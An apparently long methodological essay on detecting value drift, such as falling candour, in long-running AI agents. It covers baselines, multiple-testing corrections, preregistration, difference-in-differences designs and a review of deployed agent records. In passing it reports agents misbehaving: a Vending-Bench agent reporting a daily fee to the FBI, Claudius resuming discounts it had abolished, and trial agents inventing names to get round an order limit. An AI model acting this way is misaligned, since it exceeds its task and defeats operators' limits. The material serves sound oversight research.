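An agent in use also changes when its operator edits the harness, tidies its memory or installs a new model. Suppose the operator compares each version with the previous one and accepts it if a test shows that candour changed by less than 5 percentage points. If each update lowers candour by 2 points, five updates lower it from 80 to 70 percent, though every step is within the margin. Larger studies make this decline more likely to go unnoticed. With 103 runs per arm, each 2-point step would pass the test more than 99 percent of the time.

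Medical researchers face this problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly less effective than an existing one. They may accept a small loss because the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Because only a loss matters, they need only one of the two tests. (The office experimenters would need 12 runs per arm for such a test instead of 17.) But if each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the small losses can accumulate, which statisticians call biocreep. In principle, a series of successful trials could end with a drug that works no better than a placebo.

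The remedy is to keep the original treatment as a permanent baseline, so that one margin limits the total loss. For the office agent, that baseline is the day-one snapshot. The third version would be 6 points less candid than the snapshot, so it would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Adding up the estimated changes between successive versions is less precise than comparing with the snapshot directly. With 17 new runs per arm in each comparison, the total after five steps has a standard error of 3.8 points, while a direct comparison of the fifth version with the snapshot has a standard error of 1.7.

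A permanent baseline can be hard to keep when the agent uses a hosted model, because the provider may withdraw the model. Before that happens, the experimenters can save a large set of answers from the snapshot, so that the current judge can score old and new answers together. They can't try new scenarios on the model after it is withdrawn, so the original battery should be broad.

Sometimes the operator wants the agent to change, for example by leaving minor delays out of its reports. A new baseline then makes sense, but the operator should record the reason for it before testing the new version and continue to report how far the new version is from the original baseline. Otherwise the operator could start a new baseline whenever a version failed, and the small changes would add up again.

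## Many values measured at once, and preregistration

So far the office experimenters have measured only candour. If they didn't know which value would drift, they would probably measure several, such as caution, confidentiality and fairness. Suppose they use twenty scales, each with its own test battery, and test each for drift at the 5 percent level. If nothing has drifted and the scales are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is

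1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Each experiment produces one false finding on average. If the scales are related, false findings tend to occur together, which lowers the 64 percent chance of at least one but not the average. Checking one scale ten times without correction raises its false-alarm rate to about 19 percent, so with twenty independent scales the chance of at least one false finding exceeds 98 percent. Extra models and scoring rules add more tests.

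### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | What it limits | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One primary scale | False alarms on that scale | Changes on other scales are only suggestive |
| Holm's correction | The chance of any false finding | Misses more real drifts |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | The average share of false findings among the flagged scales | Requires independent or positively related tests |
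| e-BH | The same share, during continuous monitoring | Misses even more real drifts |
| One overall test | The chance of claiming drift when nothing drifted | Doesn't show which value drifted |
| Multilevel model | No error rate, but it reduces the typical error of the estimates | Can shrink a real drift that affects only one value |

Holm's correction and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure both start by ordering the p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed.) Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the *k*-th smallest with *k* × 0.05/20, finds the largest *k* that passes, and flags that scale and all those above it. These are the six smallest p-values from an invented experiment, in which the other fourteen are above 0.05:

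| Rank | Scale | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Candour | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Asking before acting | 0.0020 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | Confidentiality | 0.0080 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | Fairness | 0.0090 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | Thrift | 0.0300 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | Patience | 0.0410 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

Without correction, the experimenters would report six drifts. With the Holm procedure, which stops at confidentiality, they would report two. With Benjamini–Hochberg, they would report four. Confidentiality is one of the four even though it misses its own threshold, because it has a smaller p-value than fairness, which passes.

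Patra and Jha simulated 20,000 studies with twenty independent outcomes, three of which had real effects. Uncorrected tests found an average of 2.4 of the three, but on average 22 percent of a study's findings were false. With Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the tests found an average of 1.5 real effects, and with Holm correction 1.3. Benjamini–Hochberg produced at least one false finding in 11 percent of studies, and Holm in 4.5 percent. Holm is therefore better for claiming that a particular value has drifted, and Benjamini–Hochberg for choosing which values to study next.

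### Monitoring twenty scales continuously

Experimenters who check results throughout a run can give each scale its own e-process. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced e-BH, which adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to this kind of evidence and works however the scales depend on one another. With twenty scales, it flags one scale if its evidence reaches 400, two if both reach 200, or four if all reach 100. For the office agent with a known starting rate, reaching 400 after a 5-point drop takes about 812 answers, twice as many as reaching 20. In Patra and Jha's simulation, e-BH found only 0.4 to 0.6 of the three real effects.

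A scale can also lose its flag because the evidence on another scale falls. With two scales, e-BH requires evidence of 40 to flag one, or 20 on each to flag both. If candour and caution both stand at 25, it flags both, but if caution then falls to 15, candour loses its flag although its own evidence hasn't changed. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows that using each scale's highest evidence so far would keep the flags but can break the guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, the rate of false discoveries was about 8 percent above its limit. Converting the highest evidence *E* to a smaller number first, such as √*E* − 1, restores the guarantee, but *E* must then reach about 161,000 to count as 400.

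Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that an e-process that is valid for one scale may stop being valid if the experimenters decide when to stop by looking at all the scales, because one scale's past results may predict another's future ones. An agent's notes could create such a link. The guarantee still holds if "no drift" means that the agent's rate is at least 80 percent at every checkpoint, whatever its notes contain, and not just on average over possible histories.

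### The price in runs, and the risk of averaging

A Bonferroni correction tests every scale at 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which is also Holm's first threshold. The required difference for significance rises from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. For 80 percent power to detect a 5-point drift, the experimenters then need

*n* = 2 × (3.02 + 0.84)² × 0.0024/0.05² ≈ 29 runs per arm

instead of 16. A t-test at this strict threshold raises the number to about 31. The price grows slowly with the number of scales, from 23 runs for five scales to 36 for a hundred, but each scale also needs its own 200 answers per run.

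Averaging all twenty scales into one score avoids the correction for multiple comparisons but can hide the drift. If candour falls by 5 points and the other scales stay the same, the average falls by 0.25 points, and detecting that takes about 300 runs per arm even if the scales are independent. If candour falls by 5 points while deference to the user rises by 5, the average doesn't change.

An overall test can avoid this cancellation by squaring each scale's difference, measured in standard errors, and adding the squares. If nothing has drifted and the scales are independent, the total exceeds 31.4 in 5 percent of experiments. With 16 runs per arm, this test detects a 5-point drift in a single value about 33 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the Bonferroni correction. If all twenty values drift by 2 points, the overall test detects the change about 91 percent of the time,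 while the Bonferroni correction finds at least one drift 47 percent of the time.

A significant overall test doesn't show which scales drifted. If only candour has drifted and the experimenters then test each of the twenty scales at the usual 5 percent level, they have a 62 percent chance of at least one false finding among the other nineteen. Closed testing limits this risk by flagging a scale only if its own test is significant and the overall test is also significant for every group of scales that includes it.

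A multilevel model estimates all the drifts together and pulls each estimate towards the average drift. This counteracts the usual overestimation of the largest observed changes, but it works badly when only one value drifts. Suppose candour has fallen by 5 points and the other values are stable. The variance of the true drifts is then about 1.2 squared points, and with 16 runs per arm the noise in each estimate has a variance of 3. The model retains only 1.2/(1.2 + 3), or 28 percent, of candour's distance from the average, and so estimates a fall of about 1.6 points. For the office agent, I would make candour the primary outcome and apply Holm's correction to the rest.

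### Choices that can create drift

Analysts can also test many hypotheses without noticing, by making choices after they have seen the data. Suppose a stable office agent has three early checkpoints and three late ones, with 200 answers each. If the analysts use the highest early score as the baseline and the lowest late score as the end point, they will see a fall of about 4.8 points on average, which is almost as large as the smallest drift of interest. If they run a one-sided 5 percent test in whichever direction the score moved, the false-alarm rate is 10 percent.

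The wording of a prompt can matter even more. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the share of texts that the model Mistral labelled as opposing abortion ranged from 37.1 to 53.9 percent depending on the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two AI judges equivalent instructions in different words, and the majority verdict changed on several of ten questions. The effect of wording would largely cancel out if every checkpoint were tested with the same prompt, but experimenters who try several prompts and keep the one that shows the clearest decline are selecting for noise.

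*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists many choices that researchers make in these experiments, including whether to clear an agent's memory between trials and when to retry a failed response. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether an initial number biases models' later estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The bias ranged from reversed to stronger than is typical in people. Some of that range may reflect real differences between the nine models and five questions, but a researcher who reported only a few combinations could have supported almost any conclusion.

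### What to register and what to leave open

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For the office experiment, it should settle at least these choices:

| Choice | Possible rule |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline and end point | Day one and session 200 |
| Outcomes | Candour first, then the other nineteen scales with Holm's correction |
| Paraphrases | All ten wordings, averaged |
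| Judge | A named version and exact prompt, with all answers scored at the end |
| Crashed runs | Restart from the last snapshot, and report results with and without these runs |
| Direction | Count both falls and rises |
| Size and stopping | 16 runs per arm, with no early stopping |

The plan also needs the exact model version, all the prompts and the rules for memory. Vaccaro recommends disclosing the pilot work too, including how many prompts the researchers tried, because they may have chosen the final one for its result. Dishonest researchers can still lie about this. Vaccaro argues that cheap repetition makes it easier to search for a desired result, in reply to the common objection that AI experiments are so cheap to repeat that registration is pointless. Long drift experiments are expensive to repeat, but the same reply applies because reanalysing their logs costs almost nothing.

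Evidence from psychology suggests that preregistration matters. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which 96 percent of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from selective reporting, since researchers may also choose different hypotheses for Registered Reports.

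Researchers can change a preregistered plan if they report the change. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), the researchers planned to include an agent from another company. The failure under study occurred in none of that agent's 120 pilot episodes, so they dropped the agent under a rule they had registered. They acknowledge that this left their result untested on an independent model. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), the researchers registered a limit on repeated orders but withdrew it before the main run because agents in trial runs got around it by inventing new names.

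Many analyses can stay exploratory. The office experimenters might read the notes of the agents that changed most, look for the session where a decline began, or compare clients who welcome bad news with those who don't. They should label these analyses as exploratory and test any promising pattern on new runs.

### When the model is replaced before the study ends

Experimenters can also answer the objection that models change too quickly for a detailed plan by registering a script that accepts any model, along with a rule for choosing the model. They can then still use the plan if a provider retires the office agent's model before session 200, or releases a better one while they are writing the plan. The script can include conditional steps, such as switching to a harder set of scenarios if a new model's day-one score is above 95 percent.

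Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use the frequent release of new models to guard against p-hacking. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't have tuned the procedure to that model's answers, because the model wasn't available yet. For the models in the study, the median wait would have been about ten days.

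Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. Models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020 and judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The tests covered 20 models and 11 configurations. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the registered test on Grok 4.20, which was released six days after registration, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

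In the diary task, configurations that had crossed the threshold for a false effect on one model crossed it again on the next model 27 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for all valid results. Searching for a good configuration therefore gave almost no advantage on the next model. In the review task, the figures were 26 and 12 percent, so some of the advantage remained. The high false-positive rate in the diary task is partly due to a lenient threshold of 53 percent. A one-sided 5 percent test would have required 59 percent.

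The method is also limited for a drift study because a result from one model may not hold for its successor, though the script makes it easy to repeat the test.

### A registered study of memory in tool-using agents

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) ran a pilot of 9,940 episodes, each a single session, and then a registered study of 13,500 more. They measured task success rather than values, testing whether agents acted correctly on facts from earlier sessions. For example, a user might agree on a refund in one session, revise the amount in the next and request payment in a third. The agent succeeded only if it paid the latest amount. In the pilot, agents without memory never succeeded at such tasks.

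The pilot used GPT-4.1 mini and tested each type of memory in a simple version and then in a more realistic one, which completely changed some conclusions. When the simple version made summaries by cutting off text, agents succeeded with updated facts in 0 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the type of work. When a language model wrote the summaries, they succeeded in 70 to 100 percent. In early runs, some agents paid refunds too soon and the scoring wrongly credited later sessions, so the researchers began to count only what an agent achieved within the session being scored.

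The pilot also shows how Holm's correction can change a result. When the researchers added outdated records to the memory, success fell by 20 points with a store of extracted facts and by 25 points with a hybrid system. The 20-point drop had an uncorrected p-value of 0.013 but was not significant after correction. The 25-point drop remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.030.

For the registered study, Mishra and Mishra added GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran GPT-4.1 mini with three random seeds. They used the same model to maintain the memory throughout. They recorded the plan in the public history of their code repository, which is weaker proof than an independent registry because authors can set its dates themselves.

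In the pilot, memory that retrieved similar passages handled updated facts poorly, with success rates of 35 to 70 percent. The registered study confirmed that this kind of memory did worse than written summaries for all three models, but its success rate varied by model and task. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 95 percent of IT tasks and 30 percent of personal-assistant tasks, while GPT-4.1 succeeded in 45 and 60 percent. Mishra and Mishra therefore changed their conclusion from "retrieval is worse" to "retrieval is worse and unpredictable".

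The differences between models are too large to be due to chance, but the evidence that results vary between seeds is weaker. In customer support, GPT-4.1 mini scored 45, 90 and 75 percent with the three seeds. Each score rests on about 20 relevant tasks, so at a true rate of 70 percent, chance would produce an average gap of about 17 points between the best and worst of three seeds. The average gap for retrieval across all nine combinations of work and difficulty was 16 points, and the 45-point gap in customer support was the largest. The claim of unpredictability also needs a new test because it came from the registered data.

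After the registered study, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on customer support and reported the result separately as a diagnostic. Even with a full transcript of earlier sessions, it succeeded in only 75 percent of tasks with updated facts, compared with 100 percent for the three registered models. It often quoted the correct refund but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was the user's word. This counted as a failure, although it may have been good judgment.

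## Before-and-after comparisons and cohorts when agents cannot be randomised

The office experimenters could randomly choose which agents kept notes, but companies that use agents rarely do this. An operator may switch memory on for its busiest teams in March and ask only later whether their agents have become less candid. Ecologists face the same problem when they study coastal power plants, whose sites are not chosen at random. They often use a before-after-control-impact (BACI) design, in which they measure affected and unaffected places before and after an event, then subtract the change in the unaffected places from the change in the affected ones.

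Suppose the agents that got memory fall from 80 to 73 percent candid answers, while those without it fall from 81 to 78:

*effect* = (73 − 80) − (78 − 81) = −7 − (−3) = −4

If we looked only at the agents with memory, we would attribute their whole 7-point drop to memory, although the agents without it also dropped 3 points. Comparing the two groups only after March would give a difference of −5, which includes the initial 1-point gap. Subtracting the 3-point drop from the 7-point drop gives an estimated effect of −4 points, a calculation economists call difference-in-differences.

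The extra subtraction makes the estimate less precise. If each of the four figures is based on 200 independent answers, the estimate has a standard error of 5.8 points. If agents also differ in how much they drift, with the standard deviation of 4 points assumed earlier, detecting a 4-point effect with 80 percent power requires about 32 agents per group.

### From one control site to several

The simplest before-and-after studies sampled the affected site once before the event and once after it, so they couldn't distinguish the effect of a power plant, for example, from that of a season (Underwood, 1996, *Environmental Design and Analysis in Marine Environmental Sampling*). In 1979, Green added a control site, also sampled once before and once after (Underwood, 1996).

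Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, point out the error in Green's design, which is that many samples from one day can show precisely how many animals were there that day, but not how much the number fluctuates from week to week. They recommend sampling both sites at the same time on many dates and calculating the difference between the sites for each date. The effects of a storm that hits both sites then largely cancel. In the office example, the agents with memory average 1 point below the others before March and 5 points below them afterwards, so the difference again changes by −4 points. How much the difference varies between dates shows whether a change of that size is unusual. Underwood advises choosing the dates at random, because regular sampling can coincide with a cycle. Checkpoints at the end of every month, for example, would always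 fall near the same deadlines for the office agents.

Underwood also objects to relying on a single control site, since two populations often diverge without any human cause. The abstract of Underwood (1994), *On beyond BACI*, calls conclusions from such designs "illogical". Stewart-Oaten and colleagues had argued that a local event large and lasting enough to mislead would rarely go unnoticed. For agents, Underwood's argument is stronger, because copies of one agent can drift apart for no visible reason and extra controls are easy to add.

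Suppose one agent with memory falls by 7 points, while five controls change by 0, −1, −3, −5 and −6. The controls' average change is −3, so the estimated effect of memory is −4 points. With only one control, the estimate could have ranged from −7 to −1, depending on which one was used. The agent with memory fell furthest of the six, but this would happen one time in six even if memory had no effect and the agents were otherwise comparable. With 19 controls, it would happen one time in 20. Even then, a claim about memory in general would require testing several agents with memory.

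### How much simpler designs mislead

Christie, Amano and colleagues simulated environmental changes using figures from 47 ecological datasets (*Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses*). Before-after control-impact (BACI) designs got the direction of the effect right in at least 94 percent of simulations. Before-and-after comparisons without a control did so in about 76 percent, and comparisons with a control site only after the event in about 75 percent. Following the affected sites only after the event was no better than chance. Increasing the number of sites from 2 to 50 of each kind improved these three simpler designs by at most half a percentage point, because larger samples made their estimates more precise without removing the bias. But the simulation defines the true effect as the change at affected sites minus the change at control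 sites, which is exactly what BACI estimates. It therefore can't show how often the control sites differ from what would have happened at the affected sites without the event.

Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, imitated simpler designs by leaving out parts of 49 real environmental datasets. In the non-randomised datasets, they estimated the standard deviation of the bias at 0.645 for before-and-after comparisons, 0.091 for comparisons after the event and 0.017 for before-after control-impact (BACI) designs. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.700, so the bias of a before-and-after comparison was typically almost as large as the effect. These figures depend on a model that the researchers couldn't check without randomised experiments. They also searched for studies that had used BACI, and the people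 who ran those studies may have chosen it because they expected simpler designs to fail. Even so, the large bias of before-and-after comparisons is a warning for studies of hosted agents, whose model service can change at any time.

Studies that apply the full design to language-model agents are rare, and there seem to be none on value drift. Most research on agent memory compares conditions without measuring the agents beforehand. *MemDelta* (2026), for example, makes six comparisons between memory strategies, changing only one factor in each. The closest case is the paired model-replacement test in AgingBench, which measured retained facts rather than values.

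### Parallel trends

Subtracting the controls' change is justified only if the agents with memory would have changed by the same amount as the controls had they not received it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains this assumption, known as parallel trends. The groups may start at different levels, but the reason some agents got memory must not also affect how their candour changes. For example, the busiest teams might have become more impatient with bad news anyway. If the operator instead chose agents that happened to score badly in February, their scores would tend to recover even without memory, and memory would seem to help.

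Whether trends are parallel can depend on the scale. Suppose candour falls from 80 to 75 percent with memory and from 95 to 90 percent without it. Both groups lose 5 points, so the estimated effect is zero. But omissions increase by a quarter with memory (from 20 to 25 percent) and double without it (from 5 to 10 percent), so on a relative scale memory appears to protect candour. Choosing controls with similar starting scores largely avoids this problem. Otherwise, experimenters should choose the scale using only data from before the event. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues did this for a small marine arthropod near the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. The difference between the two sites was larger when the animals were more abundant, and taking logarithms largely removed this pattern.

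Experimenters can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the event, but passing this check is only weak evidence that they would have stayed parallel without it. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which boys' and girls' average heights rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. A comparison that relied on the earlier parallel growth could wrongly attribute the divergence to bar mitzvahs, which boys have at that age. The check can also miss an existing trend. Suppose memory has no effect, but the gap between the groups grows by 4 points in every period. With a standard error of 5.8 points, the check would miss the earlier divergence about 90 percent of the time, and the experimenters would then wrongly attribute the next 4 points to memory.

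It is more useful to calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn the result. If the gap never changed by more than 2 points in a comparable period before March, the trends would have to diverge by twice that much afterwards to explain an estimate of −4. (The full method also allows for sampling error.) Two control groups can also bound the effect. Suppose that, among agents without memory, candour falls by 1 point in quiet teams and by 5 points in hectic ones. If the change in agents with memory would otherwise have been between those two figures, the effect of memory is between −6 and −2 points.

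The baseline must also be free of the event's effects. If users hear in February that their agents will soon remember them, they may start spelling out their preferences early, and part of the change will already be in the "before" scores.

### Spillover and other events

Underwood describes dredging for an airport runway in a bay. If fine sediment spreads across the whole bay, it harms the control sites too, and a comparison between sites shows no effect. The remedy is to add control sites in other bays. Agents can similarly affect one another through shared notes, folders and messages. In the office example, the agents without memory lost 3 points. If they lost those points because they copied upbeat reports that the other agents had left in a shared folder, the true effect of memory was −7 points, not −4. The operator therefore needs some controls in the same teams and others that share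 nothing with the agents under study. A decline only in the controls that share a folder would suggest spillover.

A change in the model service cancels out if it affects both groups equally, but an event that affects only the agents with memory doesn't. For example, switching on memory may also bring a new system prompt and new tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that subtracting the score of an agent without memory no longer isolates the effect of memory if the model, prompt, harness version or scoring changes at the same time. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) gives an example from a test of task success. Two memory methods ran on the same model, but their harnesses scored 79.8 and 72.0 without any memory, and this accounted for most of the difference in their final scores. The office operator could avoid this by giving the controls the new prompt and tools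 on the same day, with a memory store that stays empty.

### Why many checkpoints can give false confidence

Before-and-after comparisons are also vulnerable to temporal pseudoreplication, the error of treating successive checkpoints as independent. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed how serious this error can be. They took data on women's wages in the 50 US states over 21 years, invented laws that took effect in random states and years, and tested whether the laws had changed wages. Tests at the 5 percent level should flag about one in 20 laws that never existed, but these flagged as many as 45 percent.

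Longer series raised the false-alarm rate. In simulations based on the wage data, it was about 5 percent with two years of data, 15 percent with seven and 49 percent with 21. Having more states did not lower it. In artificial data, the rate rose from 5 to 37 percent as the correlation between consecutive years' random deviations rose from 0 to 0.8.

Stewart-Oaten and colleagues give an approximate formula for how much a correlation *ρ* between consecutive differences inflates the test statistic:

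*inflation* = √((1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*))

With a correlation of 0.5, the statistic is 1.7 times too large, and a nominal 5 percent test gives a false alarm about 26 percent of the time. The simplest fix is to average each agent's checkpoints before the event into one score and those after it into another, then analyse the change between the two. Bertrand and colleagues found that this works even with about ten groups, if the test accounts for the small number of groups.

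### Age, date and model version

A longitudinal cohort study follows groups that started at different times. In research on people, age is time since birth, period is the calendar date and the events that affect everyone then, and cohort is usually the year of birth. For agents, age is the number of sessions completed. Period is the date on which they work, including the tasks and service updates at that time. Cohort is the start date, which determines the model version and harness they begin with.

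These invented scores show the percentage of candid answers from three cohorts that work at the same pace:

| Started in | January | March | May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| March | | 80 | 78 |
| May | | | 80 |

The agents may lose 1 point of candour per month of work. But the table would look the same if age had no effect, updates to the service made all agents 1 point less candid per month, and newer model versions made each month's new agents 1 point more candid than the last. If all three influences are linear, then apart from a constant,

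*candour* = *a* × age + *p* × date + *c* × start

Since the date is the start plus the age, this equals

(*a* + *p*) × age + (*p* + *c*) × start

The data can determine only the two sums, however many agents the experimenters follow.

Researchers who study people need outside assumptions to separate the three effects, because they cannot start the same person again at a later date. Experimenters can start the same day-one agent in January, March and May. If the weights and harness are fixed, *c* is zero. Comparing the copies at the same age then gives *p*, and subtracting *p* from the first sum gives *a*. If the agents in the table were such copies, their constant starting score of 80 would mean that *p* is zero and the decline comes from age. With a hosted model, an unannounced update could make the May copy a different agent, in which case *c* might not be zero.

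Copies of an agent can also go through sessions at different speeds. One copy might complete 200 sessions in a week and another in 200 days. If both copies' scores fall by 5 points, the number of sessions explains the drop better than elapsed time does. The comparison is fair only if both copies get the same tasks, which probably means using a simulated user.

People often do better on a test they have taken before, which is called a practice effect. Testing forked copies of an agent, rather than the agent itself, prevents this effect. Where forking is impossible, researchers can detect it by leaving one cohort untested until late in the study.

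### Memory switched on in waves

Operators often introduce changes in stages, as Anthropic did with the changes behind the Claude Code complaints in 2026. If agents are given memory in stages, those still waiting for it can serve as controls for those that already have it. But Roth and colleagues warn that the standard regression also uses units that have already changed as controls for those that change later. This is especially misleading for slow drift. Suppose memory lowers candour by 2 points per month, and one wave of agents gets it in January and another in March. Both waves lose 4 points between March and May, so comparing them suggests that memory had no effect on the second wave. If the drift sped up over time, memory would even seem to improve candour. The controls should therefore be only agents that don't yet have memory.

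Waves also allow some versions of the parallel-trends assumption to be partly tested, whereas the assumption can't be tested when all affected units change at once, as *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes. An operator that plans to give every agent memory eventually can also randomise the order of the waves. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that the standard estimator is then unbiased for a weighted average of the effects. The weights may not suit the operator's question, so each wave is still worth reporting separately.

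### Agents that disappear

Cohort studies of people lose participants who move away, fall ill or die. Cohorts of agents lose members too, often because of how the agents behave. Suppose 100 agents each score 80 percent at the start. By session 200, half still score 80 and half have fallen to 70, so the average is 75. If operators have shut down 40 of the 50 agents that declined, the survivors average 78.3 percent, and a 5-point drop looks like 1.7 points. If the operators reset those 40 agents to their starting state instead, and the records still list them under their old names, the average is 79 and the drop looks like 1 point.

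A control group doesn't solve this problem. If operators watch agents with memory more closely and reset them sooner, the difference-in-differences estimate will make memory look safer than it is. Comparing each survivor with its own starting score doesn't help either, because the agents that changed most are missing.

Selective loss can also create apparent drift. Suppose half of the agents always score 90 percent for frankness and half always score 70. If users dislike bad news and abandon all the higher-scoring agents, the average falls from 80 to 70 although no agent has changed. Comparing the remaining agents with their own starting scores does solve the problem in this case.

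Operators should record the date and reason for every reset and shutdown, and report how many agents each group lost. They can also calculate bounds on the average score. If the 40 missing agents in the first example could have scored anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, the average for all 100 is between 71 and 79 percent. It is better to save each agent's full state before resetting it and give the battery to a fork. The fork's score may still understate the eventual drift, because the agent might have declined further by session 200. Experimenters can let a saved copy finish the remaining sessions with simulated users and tools, where its mistakes can't harm anyone.

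## What long-running agents in use from 2023 to 2026 can and cannot show

Most agents that have worked for weeks or months had no control group, and their operators kept changing their models, tools and tasks. Usually only one copy of each agent ran. Their records are therefore weak evidence about value drift, but they include behaviour that short tests rarely produce and that an experiment could follow up.

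The forerunners are two systems from 2023, Generative Agents and Voyager. Generative Agents placed 25 characters in a simulated town for a few days. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rumours and relationships that emerged there mainly to the characters' memories and reflections, not to their initial prompts. Voyager played the video game Minecraft and saved working programs as reusable skills. In both systems, later behaviour depended on stored experience, but neither project studied value drift.

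### The main records

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had agents run a simulated vending machine, with other language models writing the suppliers' emails. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it for about a month with help from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when the shop got newer models, more tools and an AI manager.

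In the AI Village, agents from several companies pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has a computer, and they all share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months. The project has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, which compares it to a field site.

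OpenClaw is a program for running a personal agent on one's own computer. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agent systems, it keeps long-term memory in plain text files that it loads at startup. SOUL.md contains the agent's personality and rules, and MEMORY.md contains what the agent has learned. Many of these agents post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) analysed the forum's posts, and Wilson and colleagues ran 13 of their own agents there.

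| Record | Duration | Agents | Model changes | Memory | Repeated measurements | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vending-Bench (simulation) | Up to 222 simulated days | 5 runs per model | None | Last 30,000 tokens, plus notes | Daily money and sales | Other memory sizes, one human |
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | 1 | None | Notes | Value of the business | None |
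| Project Vend, second phase | Several months | 1 shopkeeper, later with colleagues | Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Notes and a customer database | Profits | None |
| AI Village in 2025 | 9 months | 19, one per model | New models join as new agents | Kept between goals | None with fixed tasks | None |
| Moltbook, studied by Li and colleagues | About 3 weeks at most | 2.6 million registered | Unknown | Varies | Early and late posts | Shuffled votes, random posts |
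| Moltbook, studied by Wilson and colleagues | 1 week | 13, one per condition | None | OpenClaw files and summaries | About 400 sessions each | 1 default agent |

Li and colleagues list Moltbook's duration as "months", but the platform opened in late January 2026 and was less than a month old on February 19, the date of their paper. Calendar time is also a poor measure of how much use an agent has had. Wilson and colleagues' agents completed twice as many sessions in a week as the office agent does in its whole run.

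Vending-Bench is the only record in the table with several runs of the same set-up, and their results varied greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started each run with $500 and ended with an average of $2,218, but only three of its five runs made money. In the shortest run, it tried to stock products that hadn't arrived yet, declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Anthropic's shop was a single run, so a second copy of Claudius might have done much better or much worse.

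Backlund and Petersson also checked whether long contexts caused the breakdowns. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context reached the 30,000-token limit, which is good evidence that length wasn't the only cause. Forgetting could still have contributed, because a full context loses its oldest messages. Across nine models, the day the context filled up had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day sales stopped. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation calculated from the published averages is 0.81. The models differ in too many other ways for either correlation to establish a cause.

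*AutoVend* (2026) describes a newer version, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and has an Arena where several agents compete. A longer simulation gives drift more time to appear, but profit still measures ability.

### Why Claudius gave fewer discounts

In the shop's first month, customers talked Claudius into many discounts and some free items. An employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff, so a staff discount made little sense. Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. In the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The number of discounts then fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half.

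Discounts may have fallen for reasons other than Claudius giving profit more weight. Anthropic had changed the model, rewritten the instructions, opened shops in other cities and given Claudius tools that showed what each item had cost. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling, and Anthropic reports the number of discounts, not the share of requests that succeeded. If 100 requests led to 50 discounts at first and 20 requests led to 10 later, discounts would fall by 80 percent even though Claudius granted half of the requests both times.

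Some of the leniency may also have shifted to refunds, which tripled after Cash arrived as chief executive, and store credits, which doubled. Cash denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash.

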